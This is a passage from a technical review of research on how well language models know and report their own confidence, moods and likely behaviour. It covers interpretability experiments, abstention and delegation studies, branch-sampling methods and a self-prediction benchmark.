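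Ordinary writing is another likely source. People write "90% sure" far more often than "87% sure", and a model trained on their text will tend to do the same. The prompt can add to this. Ferdous notes that a prompt containing worked examples may have encouraged the model to repeat 0.90. This repetition is easy to miss. The model was nearly always right on the undamaged photographs, so a diagram of stated confidence against accuracy could not be used there to tell the nearly constant number from the token probabilities.

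### Where the number forms inside the model

In many models the stated number distinguishes right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so a habit of writing "90" can't fully explain it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the point in the text where this information about correctness first appears. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. The model read a question, its own earlier answer, a line break and then instructions for rating its confidence. The text ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

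The model could work out its confidence at the colon after the request for a rating, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it could assess the answer as soon as the answer ends, store the result in the vector at the line break, and retrieve it later. The model can't attend to later text, so at the line break it hasn't yet read the request. If changing the vector there changes the rating, the model must have formed the relevant information before it reached the request.

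Kumaran and colleagues changed the vectors in four ways. Gemma's layers run up to number 61.

| Intervention | What the researchers did | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added the difference between typical high-confidence and low-confidence vectors, or subtracted it | Rose or fell, most strongly at layers 21–25 for the line break and 30–35 for the colon |
| Patching | Blanked out the answer, then restored the original vector at one position and layer | Recovered partly from the line break (best at layer 25) and almost fully from the colon (after layer 30) |
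| Noising | Replaced a vector with an average over many questions | Changed in some cases, at both positions |
| Swapping | Inserted the vector from a different question | Moved towards the rating for that other question |

The same interventions on the token just after the line break had almost no effect. The swap is the most informative of the four interventions because it separates confidence from content. Vectors from low-confidence questions lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer well beyond the disturbance caused by vectors from other high-confidence questions. This comparison matters because a vector from a question about a different subject would disturb the model however confident it had been. The reverse swap raised the rating of low-confidence answers.

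To trace the information's route, the researchers then blocked attention between certain positions, twelve layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% in the control. Blocking the colon's direct attention to the question and answer changed the digit no more often than the control did. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed the digit in about 20% of cases, and this effect peaked some six to eight layers earlier than the effect at the colon. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. This order also fits the constraint described in the previous section, that a later position can use an earlier one's vector only from a lower layer.

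Each block left about four fifths of the digits unchanged, so the line break can't be the only route. With the original prompt, which puts more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, blocking the direct path had no effect, perhaps because those tokens pass the information along. The line break also mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers. Replacing the vector at the line break with an average did not disrupt Magistral's rating, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to copies of the information in the reasoning text.

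Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. A probe (a small classifier or regression trained on internal activations) applied to the vector at the line break explained 38%. Changing the vector just before the answer, which produces the first token's probabilities, had no effect on the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model bases its confidence on how well the answer fits the question rather than on how easily it produced the answer.

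The 38% shows that the line break holds information besides token probability, but that information may not be a good evaluation of the answer. The probe learned to predict the stated confidence, so it would also pick up any bias that affects it, such as a preference for standard spellings like the one Kim and Kang found. If the additional information were mostly about correctness, the stated confidence should identify right answers better than the token probabilities do. In Gemma it did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

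### Declining to answer

A signal inside the model matters more if it affects what the model does. In the abstention study introduced above, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then added a fifth option to the same questions, declining to answer, and told the model to choose it if no option was clearly correct. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

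The researchers predicted these choices from the token probabilities in the first round, when the model could not yet decline. They first rescaled the probabilities to match the model's accuracy on other questions. When this rescaled confidence rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of declining fell by about 12 points. At 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor they tested, including the question's difficulty and topic.

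GPT-4o still made poor use of its confidence. When it could decline to answer, 69.1% of its answers were correct, only about five percentage points more than when it had to answer everything, and it gave fewer than half as many correct answers. On a separate set of questions, the rescaled probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so a simple program that kept the most probable answers and discarded the rest should have done considerably better.

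To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B in the same way as in the other study. The model declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when they pushed its vectors towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect of steering, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice accounted for 26%.

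The steering result is large, but the 67% depends on what counts as confidence. The researchers built the steering direction from questions where the best answer was much more probable than declining and questions where it was only slightly more probable. They also measured the shift in confidence partly by the probability of the option to decline. A direction that only made the model more or less likely to pick that option would therefore produce much the same figures. Accuracy offers some independent evidence that confidence was involved. As steering made the model answer more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, which is what we would expect if it had been less sure of the additional answers.

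GPT-4o also responded to an explicit rule. The researchers told it to rate its chance of being right silently and to decline if that chance was below a threshold $T$, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Leaving out a small effect of difficulty, the threshold at which it declined half the time was

$$T_{50} \approx 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

where $c$ is its confidence in percent, taken from the first round. A model that followed the rule exactly, with $c$ as its silent rating, would have $T_{50} = c$. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o reached that point at a threshold of only 46%, so it often declined when the rule told it to answer. The silent rating may have been lower than $c$, which would make the model more obedient than the formula suggests.

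In all four models, stated confidence also improved predictions of abstention, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it predicted correctness less well than they did. The vector just before Gemma's answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence. It was no better than token confidence at identifying correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62. Gemma seems to have an internal signal that shapes both its stated confidence and its decisions to abstain but is not an especially good predictor of correctness.

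That position had no effect in the trivia experiment, where the model had not yet produced an answer to assess. Here the four options were already in the prompt, so the model could compare them before choosing.

### Handing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed an idea from research on animals and tested models without asking them to state a confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible between them. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions that shows how often the teammate is right. Before the game, Ackerman had each model answer every question alone to find out which ones it could get right.

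Delegation helps more when the model is better at choosing which questions to keep. Suppose a model and its teammate would each get half of 100 questions right. If the model delegates at random, the team scores 50 on average. If the model keeps exactly the 50 questions it can answer, it gets all of them right and the teammate gets 25 of the other 50, so the team scores 75. If the model keeps half of the questions and the correlation between keeping a question and being able to answer it is 0.3, it gets 32.5 of its 50 right on average, and the team scores 57.5.

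The highest correlation with correctness that any tested model achieved was 0.3, across four sets of science and general-knowledge questions. This figure excludes whatever the model could have inferred from visible features of a question, such as its subject and length. Ackerman also replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, to measure whether a model acts on its uncertainty even when that uncertainty is misplaced. That correlation reached almost 0.5. For the models that provide token probabilities, the calculation also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

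Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Most teams scored substantially lower than their better member would have alone. Models relied on misleading cues, and several passed on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Some also strongly preferred to delegate, or not to, whatever the question. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The pattern was similar when the model had no teammate and could only skip a question instead of delegating it.

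In the Second Chance Game, a model has to avoid its own earlier answer without seeing it. The prompt repeats a question, tells the model that its previous answer was wrong and asks for a different one. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt said only that the response had been lost. If $g$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $n$ the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

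$$\frac{g-n}{1-n}$$

which is 1 for a model that always avoids its earlier answer. Scores were generally low, and even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, passed further checks designed to rule out random guessing, choosing implausible options and adding noise. When GPT-4o did change its answer, it picked its original second choice 73% of the time on factual questions and 44% on science questions, according to the interim report. Chance would be 33%.

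GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini were among the best at avoiding their earlier answers, but OpenAI's models tended not to delegate. Ackerman takes such differences as a sign that anticipating an answer and judging its reliability are separate abilities, and that both depend on how a company trains its models.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The leading models of 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a model may decline any of them. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and admitting uncertainty loses none. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

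Gemini 3 Pro led the first ranking in November 2025. It answered 53% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it gave wrong answers to about 41% of all questions ($0.88 \times 47$) and declined about 6%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates in the Artificial Analysis ranking are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

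These rates measure how readily a model answers, not how well it separates what it knows from what it doesn't. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Comparing Sol and Astra is more informative, because Astra declined far more questions and was no less accurate. If it had declined at random, it would have lost correct answers as well as wrong ones. But Astra may also have known more than Sol, which would have made up for some lost answers, so the comparison is only moderate evidence of good judgement.

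### What the question does to the state

All of the ratings above assume that asking a model about a state doesn't change the state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested that assumption for moods. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every turn, they asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They used the probability-weighted average of the ten possible digits, which avoids the rounding caused by greedy decoding.

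For comparison, the researchers built a probe for each mood from the model's activations while it wrote as a character in that mood, such as a happy or sad one. The probes measured something real about the text, because when the researchers steered a model along a probe's direction, another model could usually tell which reply was meant to sound happier or more focused.

The probes gave very different readings before and after the model was asked for a rating. The request shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after the conversation's real next message. A question about the length of the last reply, which has nothing to do with mood, shifted it by the same amount. Where ratings and readings were significantly and positively related, readings taken before the rating request accounted for 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and readings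 taken after it accounted for 13.6%.

The question cannot have changed the earlier vectors, because attention only runs backwards. It added new positions with different vectors, and the model produced its rating from one of those. The earlier state was still available, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models read it. The probe's later reading may partly reflect the coming rating, because the model was already preparing that number at that position.

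Steering along the measured directions changed the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the ratings did depend on them to some extent. But a rating was often linked to the wrong mood. It was more closely related to the probe for its own mood than to any of the other three in only nine of the 32 combinations of model and mood, and larger models did no better.

Confidence may be different, since the blocking experiments on Gemma suggest that a model can store an assessment before the question and use it afterwards. But the 38% for confidence and the 2.0% for mood aren't comparable, because the confidence probe was trained on the stated ratings, whereas Martorell and Bianchi built their mood probe without ratings. A fair comparison would need a confidence probe built the same way, for example from texts that a model wrote in a confident or doubtful tone, and read before and after the model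 is asked for a percentage.

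## How to sample branches and compare them with a self-report

A model's rating of its own mood has no agreed true value to compare it with. A prediction of its behaviour does, because an experimenter can let the model continue from the same text many times and count what it does. Each of these independent continuations is a branch. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Fix a prefix, meaning all the text the model has so far: the instructions, the conversation and any reasoning it has already written.
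2. Sample $N$ branches from the prefix and let each run to the end of the reply.
3. Assign each branch to an outcome, such as "recommends A", "recommends B" or "no clear answer", and work out the shares.
4. Return to the prefix, add a question about how often each outcome would occur, and sample several replies in new branches.
5. Compare the average reply with the shares.

The shares estimate the answer distribution at that prefix. *Sample What You Say* (2026) defines it as

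$$\pi(a) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=a} P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that the model generates the continuation $y$, and $\varphi(y)$ is the outcome assigned to it. Replies that fit no category count as a separate "invalid" outcome. Dropping them would change the result. If 30 branches recommend A, 60 recommend B and 10 recommend neither, A has 30% of all replies but 33% of those with an answer.

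A prefix that ends partway through the reasoning should contain reasoning the model wrote itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to change models' decisions by inserting sentences into their reasoning, for example to express doubt. Sentences written by hand or by other models had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the researchers got them by resampling the model at that point. An experimenter who needs a prefix with particular content should therefore sample until the model writes one.

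### Separate branches for the question

Suppose a user asks a model to recommend one of two database designs, A or B. If the model first writes the probability that it will recommend A and then makes the recommendation in the same reply, the number may influence the recommendation. The contract experiment may have had the same problem, because its models wrote a percentage and a decision on one line. Asking for the probability afterwards is no better, because the recommendation is then already in the text the model reads.

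*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much the timing of a self-report matters. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 a question about an actress and sampled 300 replies from the start. The most common answer, Robin Tunney, was correct. But the model's single most predictable reply named Mia Sara and ended with a stated confidence of almost 100% in that answer. This was a good prediction of what the model would say from that point, because the text had already settled the answer, but a very bad prediction of what it would say from the start.

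Even with separate branches, the question adds text that the behaviour branches don't contain, so the model has to predict what it would do if nobody had asked. When the prefix includes reasoning, adding the question to that prefix matches the behaviour branches more closely than the separate conversations that Zeng and colleagues used. It also lets the model use the vectors it has already computed for the prefix.

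### When reasoning comes before the answer

Adding the words "Final Answer:" to the text and reading the next token's probabilities would take much less compute than sampling branches. *STEP* (2026) does this after each step of a model's reasoning. The method measures what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning at that point. If a model replies immediately with a single letter, the letter's probability is also the share of answers that would be that letter. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) uses letter probabilities to measure behaviour on this kind of question.

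When the model reasons first, its answer depends on text it hasn't written yet. If $r$ is a possible line of reasoning, then

$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

Suppose the model compares the two designs' costs in 25% of branches and their reliability in the other 75%. It recommends A 90% of the time after comparing costs and 10% of the time after comparing reliability. The share of branches that end in A is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1$, or 0.30. The probability of A in an immediate answer isn't part of this sum, so it could be 0.80 or any other value.

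*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first binary digit is a zero that doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until its 13th sentence, where it began to convert the number to decimal. Branches sampled from that point were much more likely to end in the right answer. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the change, presumably because it had only started the conversion.

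### A worked comparison

Return to the two database designs, and suppose that 30 of 100 branches recommend A and the other 70 recommend B. The standard error, which measures how much a share would typically vary if the experimenter repeated the sampling, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

In ten further branches, the model reports its chance of recommending A as 40%, 50%, 50%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%. The average is 60%, so the gap between the report and the behaviour is 0.30. The reports have a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, which gives their average a standard error of $11.5/\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.7 points. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

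$$\sqrt{0.046^2 + 0.037^2} \approx 0.059$$

The gap is about five times this size, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

With more than two outcomes, there is a gap for each one, and a single measure of the difference is useful. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the observed shares $p$ with the reported probabilities $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

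Here it is

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} \approx -0.208 + 0.392 = 0.184$$

or about 0.18 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It becomes infinite if the model reports 0% for something that happens even once, so a single careless zero can ruin an average. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, avoids this problem and is 0.30 here.

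Comparing only the entropies would be a mistake. A model that reported 70% for A would have swapped the two designs' shares, but its report would have the same entropy as the true shares. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* to studies that track only entropy as a model reasons, and they follow the full distribution instead.

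The next table shows how the uncertainty depends on the number of branches, assuming a true share of 30% and the same ten reports.

| Branches | Standard error of the share | Standard error of the gap | Approximate 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.208 | −0.11 to 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Five branches can't produce a share of 30%, because the nearest possible shares are 20% and 40%. If the model reported a 60% share for A and the true share were also 60%, there would still be a 9% chance of seeing A at most once in five branches, which would make a perfect report look at least 40 points too high. The average divergence for that report would be about 0.12 nats with five branches, compared with 0.005 with 100.

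Most of the uncertainty that remains after 100 branches comes from the reports, so increasing the number of branches to 1,000 has a limited effect. Thirty more reports with the same spread would reduce the standard error of the gap from 0.059 to 0.049, and they usually require generating much less text than 900 more branches. The spread of the reports also matters because a user who asks only once might get 40% or 80%.

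Zeng and colleagues used five samples for each item. For one coding problem, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, and one of the five samples did. The report was clearly too high, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Averaging over many items makes a benchmark's overall score more reliable than the result for a single item, although the noise in each item would still lower a perfect report's score.

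### Temperature, grouping and wording

The shares depend on the sampling settings. If a model chooses between A and B with a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces a 30% chance of A to about 20%. When the model reasons first, the settings affect every token of the reasoning, so no simple formula converts the shares from one temperature to another. *Thought Anchors* used a temperature of 0.6 and *Thought Branches* used 0.7, both with a top-p of 0.95. As with token probabilities, a fair question either refers to temperature 1 without filtering or states the settings.

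Errors in grouping the answers don't shrink with more branches. Suppose a second model sorts the replies and puts 5% of each kind in the wrong group. A true share of 30% becomes $0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.05$, or 32%, regardless of the number of branches. With 1,000 branches, this two-point error is larger than the standard error. Bigelow and colleagues found that their second model sometimes counted nearly identical answers as different. The self-report should use the same groups as the count, or the model being tested may divide its probability among outcomes that the experimenter has merged.

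The self-report question must make clear that it is about the model's own replies. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to output one of two options, A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It output A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%, which matched the instruction but not its behaviour. Raising the temperature to the maximum allowed, 2, would not have produced that split. On some of their tasks, the top option's logit was 14 higher than the next one's, so a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.

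*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) asks a model for the probability that its partial reasoning will lead to an answer that passes a strict check. An experimenter should compare the model's reply with the share of branches whose answers pass that check, not with the share that give any one answer.

The accuracy of a self-report also depends on how much detail the question gives. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between models' predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when they saw only an abstract description of a test, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. Asking from the full prefix avoids this problem because the model sees the exact context.

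### Branching at every token

Bigelow and colleagues developed a version of the method that samples branches at every token of a reply to find where its outcome is decided. First, GPT-3.5 writes one reply by greedy decoding, and the researchers record the most likely alternatives at each token. Next, at each position, they insert each candidate token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens, and sample 30 continuations. Finally, a second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracts the answer from each continuation.

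Let $o_{t,w}$ be the answer distribution after token $w$ at position $t$. The distribution just before that token is the average over the possible tokens:

$$o_t = \sum_w P(w)\,o_{t,w}$$

The researchers also weighted each continuation by its probability. In a comparison with a self-report, each sampled branch should count once, because likely continuations already appear more often in the sample.

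They used two methods to look for forking tokens, which are tokens that greatly change the outcome. The first measures how far $o_t$ has moved from the distribution at the start of the reply. A statistical model fits this distance with straight lines separated by sudden breaks, and they counted a reply as having a change point if the odds of at least one break were above 9 to 1.

The second method also covers tokens that the model could have chosen but didn't. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of the alternatives that would move the answer distribution by more than a set distance. With two possible answers, that distance corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points. If $h_t$ is the total at position $t$, the product of all the $(1-h_t)$ is the survival rate, the chance of getting through the whole reply without such a shift. Even a 2% risk at each of 100 tokens leaves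 a survival rate of only 13%.

The researchers analysed 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | Replies with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Following coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| School mathematics, open answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| Algebra, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| Trivia needing several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
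| Exam questions, multiple choice | 43% | 0.13 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

In the question about the actress, the most likely answer was Robin Tunney until token 34, where the model started to write "Mia Sara". In a mathematics problem, the outcome depended on a token that seems unimportant. An opening bracket led most often to the answer \$3,528, and the word "by" in the same place to \$504. Both are wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely one at the start.

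Many change points are less surprising than these. In the last-letters task, the answer distribution often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer, which naturally settled it. The survival rates may also be too low. For most of the coin questions, the model's answer was practically certain from the start. It could not have been so certain if four out of five new replies ran into a token that greatly changed the outcome, as a survival rate of 0.20 implies.

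The blog post *Token-Level Forking Paths in Reasoning Traces* describes three hand-picked examples from a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-30B, with 20 samples per token. In one, the share of correct answers rose from about 30% to 80% when the model wrote a fact about the position of a muscle. The first word of that fact, "anterior", had only a 14% chance of being sampled. If this word accounts for the whole rise, the averaging formula implies that the other possible words led to correct answers about 22% of the time, since $0.14 \times 0.80 + 0.86 \times 0.22$ is about 0.30. An accurate self-report just before the word would be 30%, even though the chance of a correct answer is 80% if the model writes "anterior" and about 22% otherwise.

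This much sampling is expensive. The GPT-3.5 experiment used about a million tokens, or \$2, per reply. Using 10 to 20 continuations instead of 30 gave similar numbers of change points, but reasoning models write much longer replies. Those in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 branches from every sentence of such a reply would take roughly 30 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 for 100 branches from the start.

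### Predicting the branches from hidden states

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's internal vectors could replace this sampling. The researchers used the forking-paths method to measure the answer distribution at each token of Llama-3.2 3B's replies to ten algebra questions. They trained a linear probe to predict that distribution from the model's vector at the same token, and tested it on token positions held out of training. A second probe made the same prediction from the vectors of another model, Gemma-2 2B, reading the same text. The probes are scored by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so lower is better.

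| Prediction based on | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama's vectors, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Gemma's vectors, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

In the database example, a divergence of 0.19 would mean predicting about 60% when the true share is 30%, and 0.11 would mean predicting about 53%. The probe on Llama's vectors was therefore far better than the simple baselines but not very precise.

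Zur and colleagues conclude that Llama's vectors may contain information about its future answers beyond what is in the text. But Gemma is a smaller model and may represent algebra less well. The choice of test positions also made the task easier, because the answer distribution often stays nearly constant for many tokens. A probe trained on some tokens of a reply can therefore do well on neighbouring tokens by identifying which part of the reply they come from. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on coding agents by testing each probe on tasks it had not been trained on.

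A second experiment gives some evidence that the vectors affect the answer. One question asked for the percentage profit or loss on a book that cost \$25.00 and sold for \$25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit, but Llama's reply ended with a 3% loss. Steering Llama towards the right answer often changed the outcome if it was done before the reply reached the word "loss", but almost never if it was done afterwards. Across four examples, steering tended to work better when the target answer was originally more likely, with a correlation of 0.64 on logarithmic scales.

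A poster by Zur and colleagues sums up the probe result as "LLMs seem to know where their paths will lead". Nobody asked Llama for a prediction, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could say where its paths lead. The probe was trained on many measured distributions to turn vectors into probabilities, and Llama had no such training. A researcher could test Llama's self-reports by asking for its answer distribution at the same tokens, in separate branches, and scoring the replies with the same divergence. A score near 0.11 would mean that Llama can report about as much as the probe can read, while a score near 0.85 would mean that the information is in the vectors but not in the replies.

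## What models say they will do and what they do when resampled

Besides asking about token probabilities, Zeng and colleagues asked models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour and compared the replies with samples of that behaviour. The tasks covered school mathematics, short Python functions, questions about social bias and requests that might be harmful. Many of the questions were about whether an edit to the prompt, such as a false hint or a demand for a particular format, would change the model's answer.

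| Task | What the model has to give | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FEATURE-RATE | How often a feature, such as a loop, appears in its output | 0.767 |
| SELF-ACCURACY | How likely it is to answer correctly | 0.789 |
| FLIP-DECISION | Whether an edit changes its most common answer | 0.756 |
| FLIP-RATE | How likely an edit is to change its answer | – |
| PERTURBATION-CHOICE | Which of three edits changes its answer most often | 0.922 |
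| COMPONENT-ATTRIBUTION | Which part of the prompt changes its answer most often when removed | 0.812 |
| CONFIDENCE-RECALL | The confidence it stated in an earlier answer | – |
| OUTPUT-PREDICTION | Its full output | – |
| EDIT-PROPOSAL | An edit that would change its answer | – |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over six leading models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered 100 questions per task. This test left out four of the nine tasks, including FLIP-RATE.

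A score near 0.8 is worse than it looks. On tasks where the model replies with a probability, a reply $r$ scores $1-(r-g)^2$, where $g$ is the observed rate. A model that always replied 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5, so it would score at least 0.75. The six models averaged only slightly more than that on FEATURE-RATE and SELF-ACCURACY. On SELF-ACCURACY, the model is even given the correct answer before it estimates how likely its own answer is to match. When Zeng and colleagues hid the correct answer, the average fell from 0.789 to 0.759.

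The high score on PERTURBATION-CHOICE instead comes from ties. By default, the benchmark samples the model once for each of the three edits. If none of the edits changes the answer, all three tie, and any choice counts as correct.

### Beating a constant reply

A model whose answers rarely change can do well on FLIP-DECISION by always predicting no change. If edits change its answer on 5% of questions, that reply is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant reply and call the difference skill, as they did for token probabilities. For the four tasks that ask for a probability, the best constant reply is the average observed rate $\bar g$, so

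$$\text{skill} = \overline{(g-\bar g)^2} - \overline{(r-g)^2}$$

where the bars over the brackets stand for averages over all questions. The first term is the variance of the observed rates, which can't exceed 0.25 for numbers between 0 and 1. Even a perfect model would therefore have a skill of at most 0.25 on these tasks. The limit is 0.5 for the yes-or-no task and about 0.67 for the two tasks with three options. It is 1 for OUTPUT-PREDICTION and EDIT-PROPOSAL, where the constant reply counts as zero. Averaged over the nine tasks, skill can't be higher than about 0.54, although Zeng and colleagues compare their results with a ceiling of 1.

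DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at 0.147. That is about 15% of the nominal maximum and over a quarter of the real one. But most of the positive skill comes from OUTPUT-PREDICTION and EDIT-PROPOSAL, the two tasks with nothing to subtract. If DeepSeek scored 0.5 on each of these, its average on the other seven would be less than 0.05. More capable models did not reliably rank higher. On FLIP-DECISION, for example, some smaller models beat the constant reply by more than several leading models did.

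Zeng and colleagues drew five samples per prompt for their worked examples but only one for the comparison of 18 models, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. With one sample, every observed rate is either 0 or 1, so the comparison tests whether a model can predict a single outcome. It can't show whether a model's predictions distinguish something it does 20% of the time from something it does 40% of the time. The researchers tested the effect of drawing more samples on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and its average skill hardly changed.

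### What the wrong predictions look like

In the example with the built-in functions, Claude Opus 4.7 made a sensible prediction that failed. The task was to write a Python function that finds how deeply the parentheses in a text are nested. Opus put the chance of calling a listed function at 0.92 because programmers usually track the deepest level with `max()`. It mentioned that an `if` statement would also work but treated this as rare, yet four of the five samples used one.

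Five samples are enough to reject that prediction. If the rate were 0.92, the chance of seeing at most one call in five samples would be

$$0.08^5 + 5 \times 0.92 \times 0.08^4 \approx 0.0002$$

Zeng and colleagues chose this example because the model got it wrong, and a search through enough cases will turn up unlikely results. But each model faced only about 125 coding problems over the benchmark's five runs, so a result this improbable would be very unlikely by chance. The figure of 0.92 might be about right as a description of how Python programmers in general would write the function.

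A mathematics problem shows the same pattern. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a false note saying that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one pound too low. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 all predicted that the note would not change their answer, because they would rely on the arithmetic. In ten samples each, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 nine times, Gemini ten times and Opus three times. GPT-5.5 and Gemini identified the conflict while solving the problem but usually gave the note priority.

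In another problem, the prompt told Opus to give a smaller number than it had calculated. Opus predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer more than removing anything else in the prompt. It had ignored the instruction in all five samples, so removing it changed nothing. In each of these cases, the prediction matches what a reader of the prompt would expect a competent, obedient assistant to do.

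Some of the other apparent errors may be sampling noise. In one coding problem, Opus used a loop in two of five samples before an edit and in all five afterwards. The most common behaviour changed, so the correct reply was yes, but Opus had said no. If the true rate before the edit was 40%, a set of five samples would include three or more with a loop about 32% of the time, and the correct reply would then have been no.

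FLIP-RATE uses more of the information, but it also counts variation that has nothing to do with the edit. It pairs each of the $K$ original answers $a_i$ with each of the $K$ new answers $b_j$ and takes the share of pairs that differ:

$$g = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_j]$$

In the loop example, 15 of the 25 pairs differ, which gives a flip rate of 0.60. Two sets of samples from the unedited prompt would give about $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$, or 0.48. A model could predict the effect of the edit perfectly and still estimate the flip rate poorly if it didn't account for how much its answers already varied.

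### Describing all the answers at once

A model could also describe its whole answer distribution in a sentence, such as "The main city of France is probably Paris but might be Toulouse or Marseille." *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to score such summaries without first sorting the answers into groups. A good summary should be as useful as the answers themselves for predicting what the model will answer next.

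To score a summary, they sample 50 answers from the model, then sample another answer and hide one of its words. A second model, the judge, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. The score is the average distance between the two predictions:

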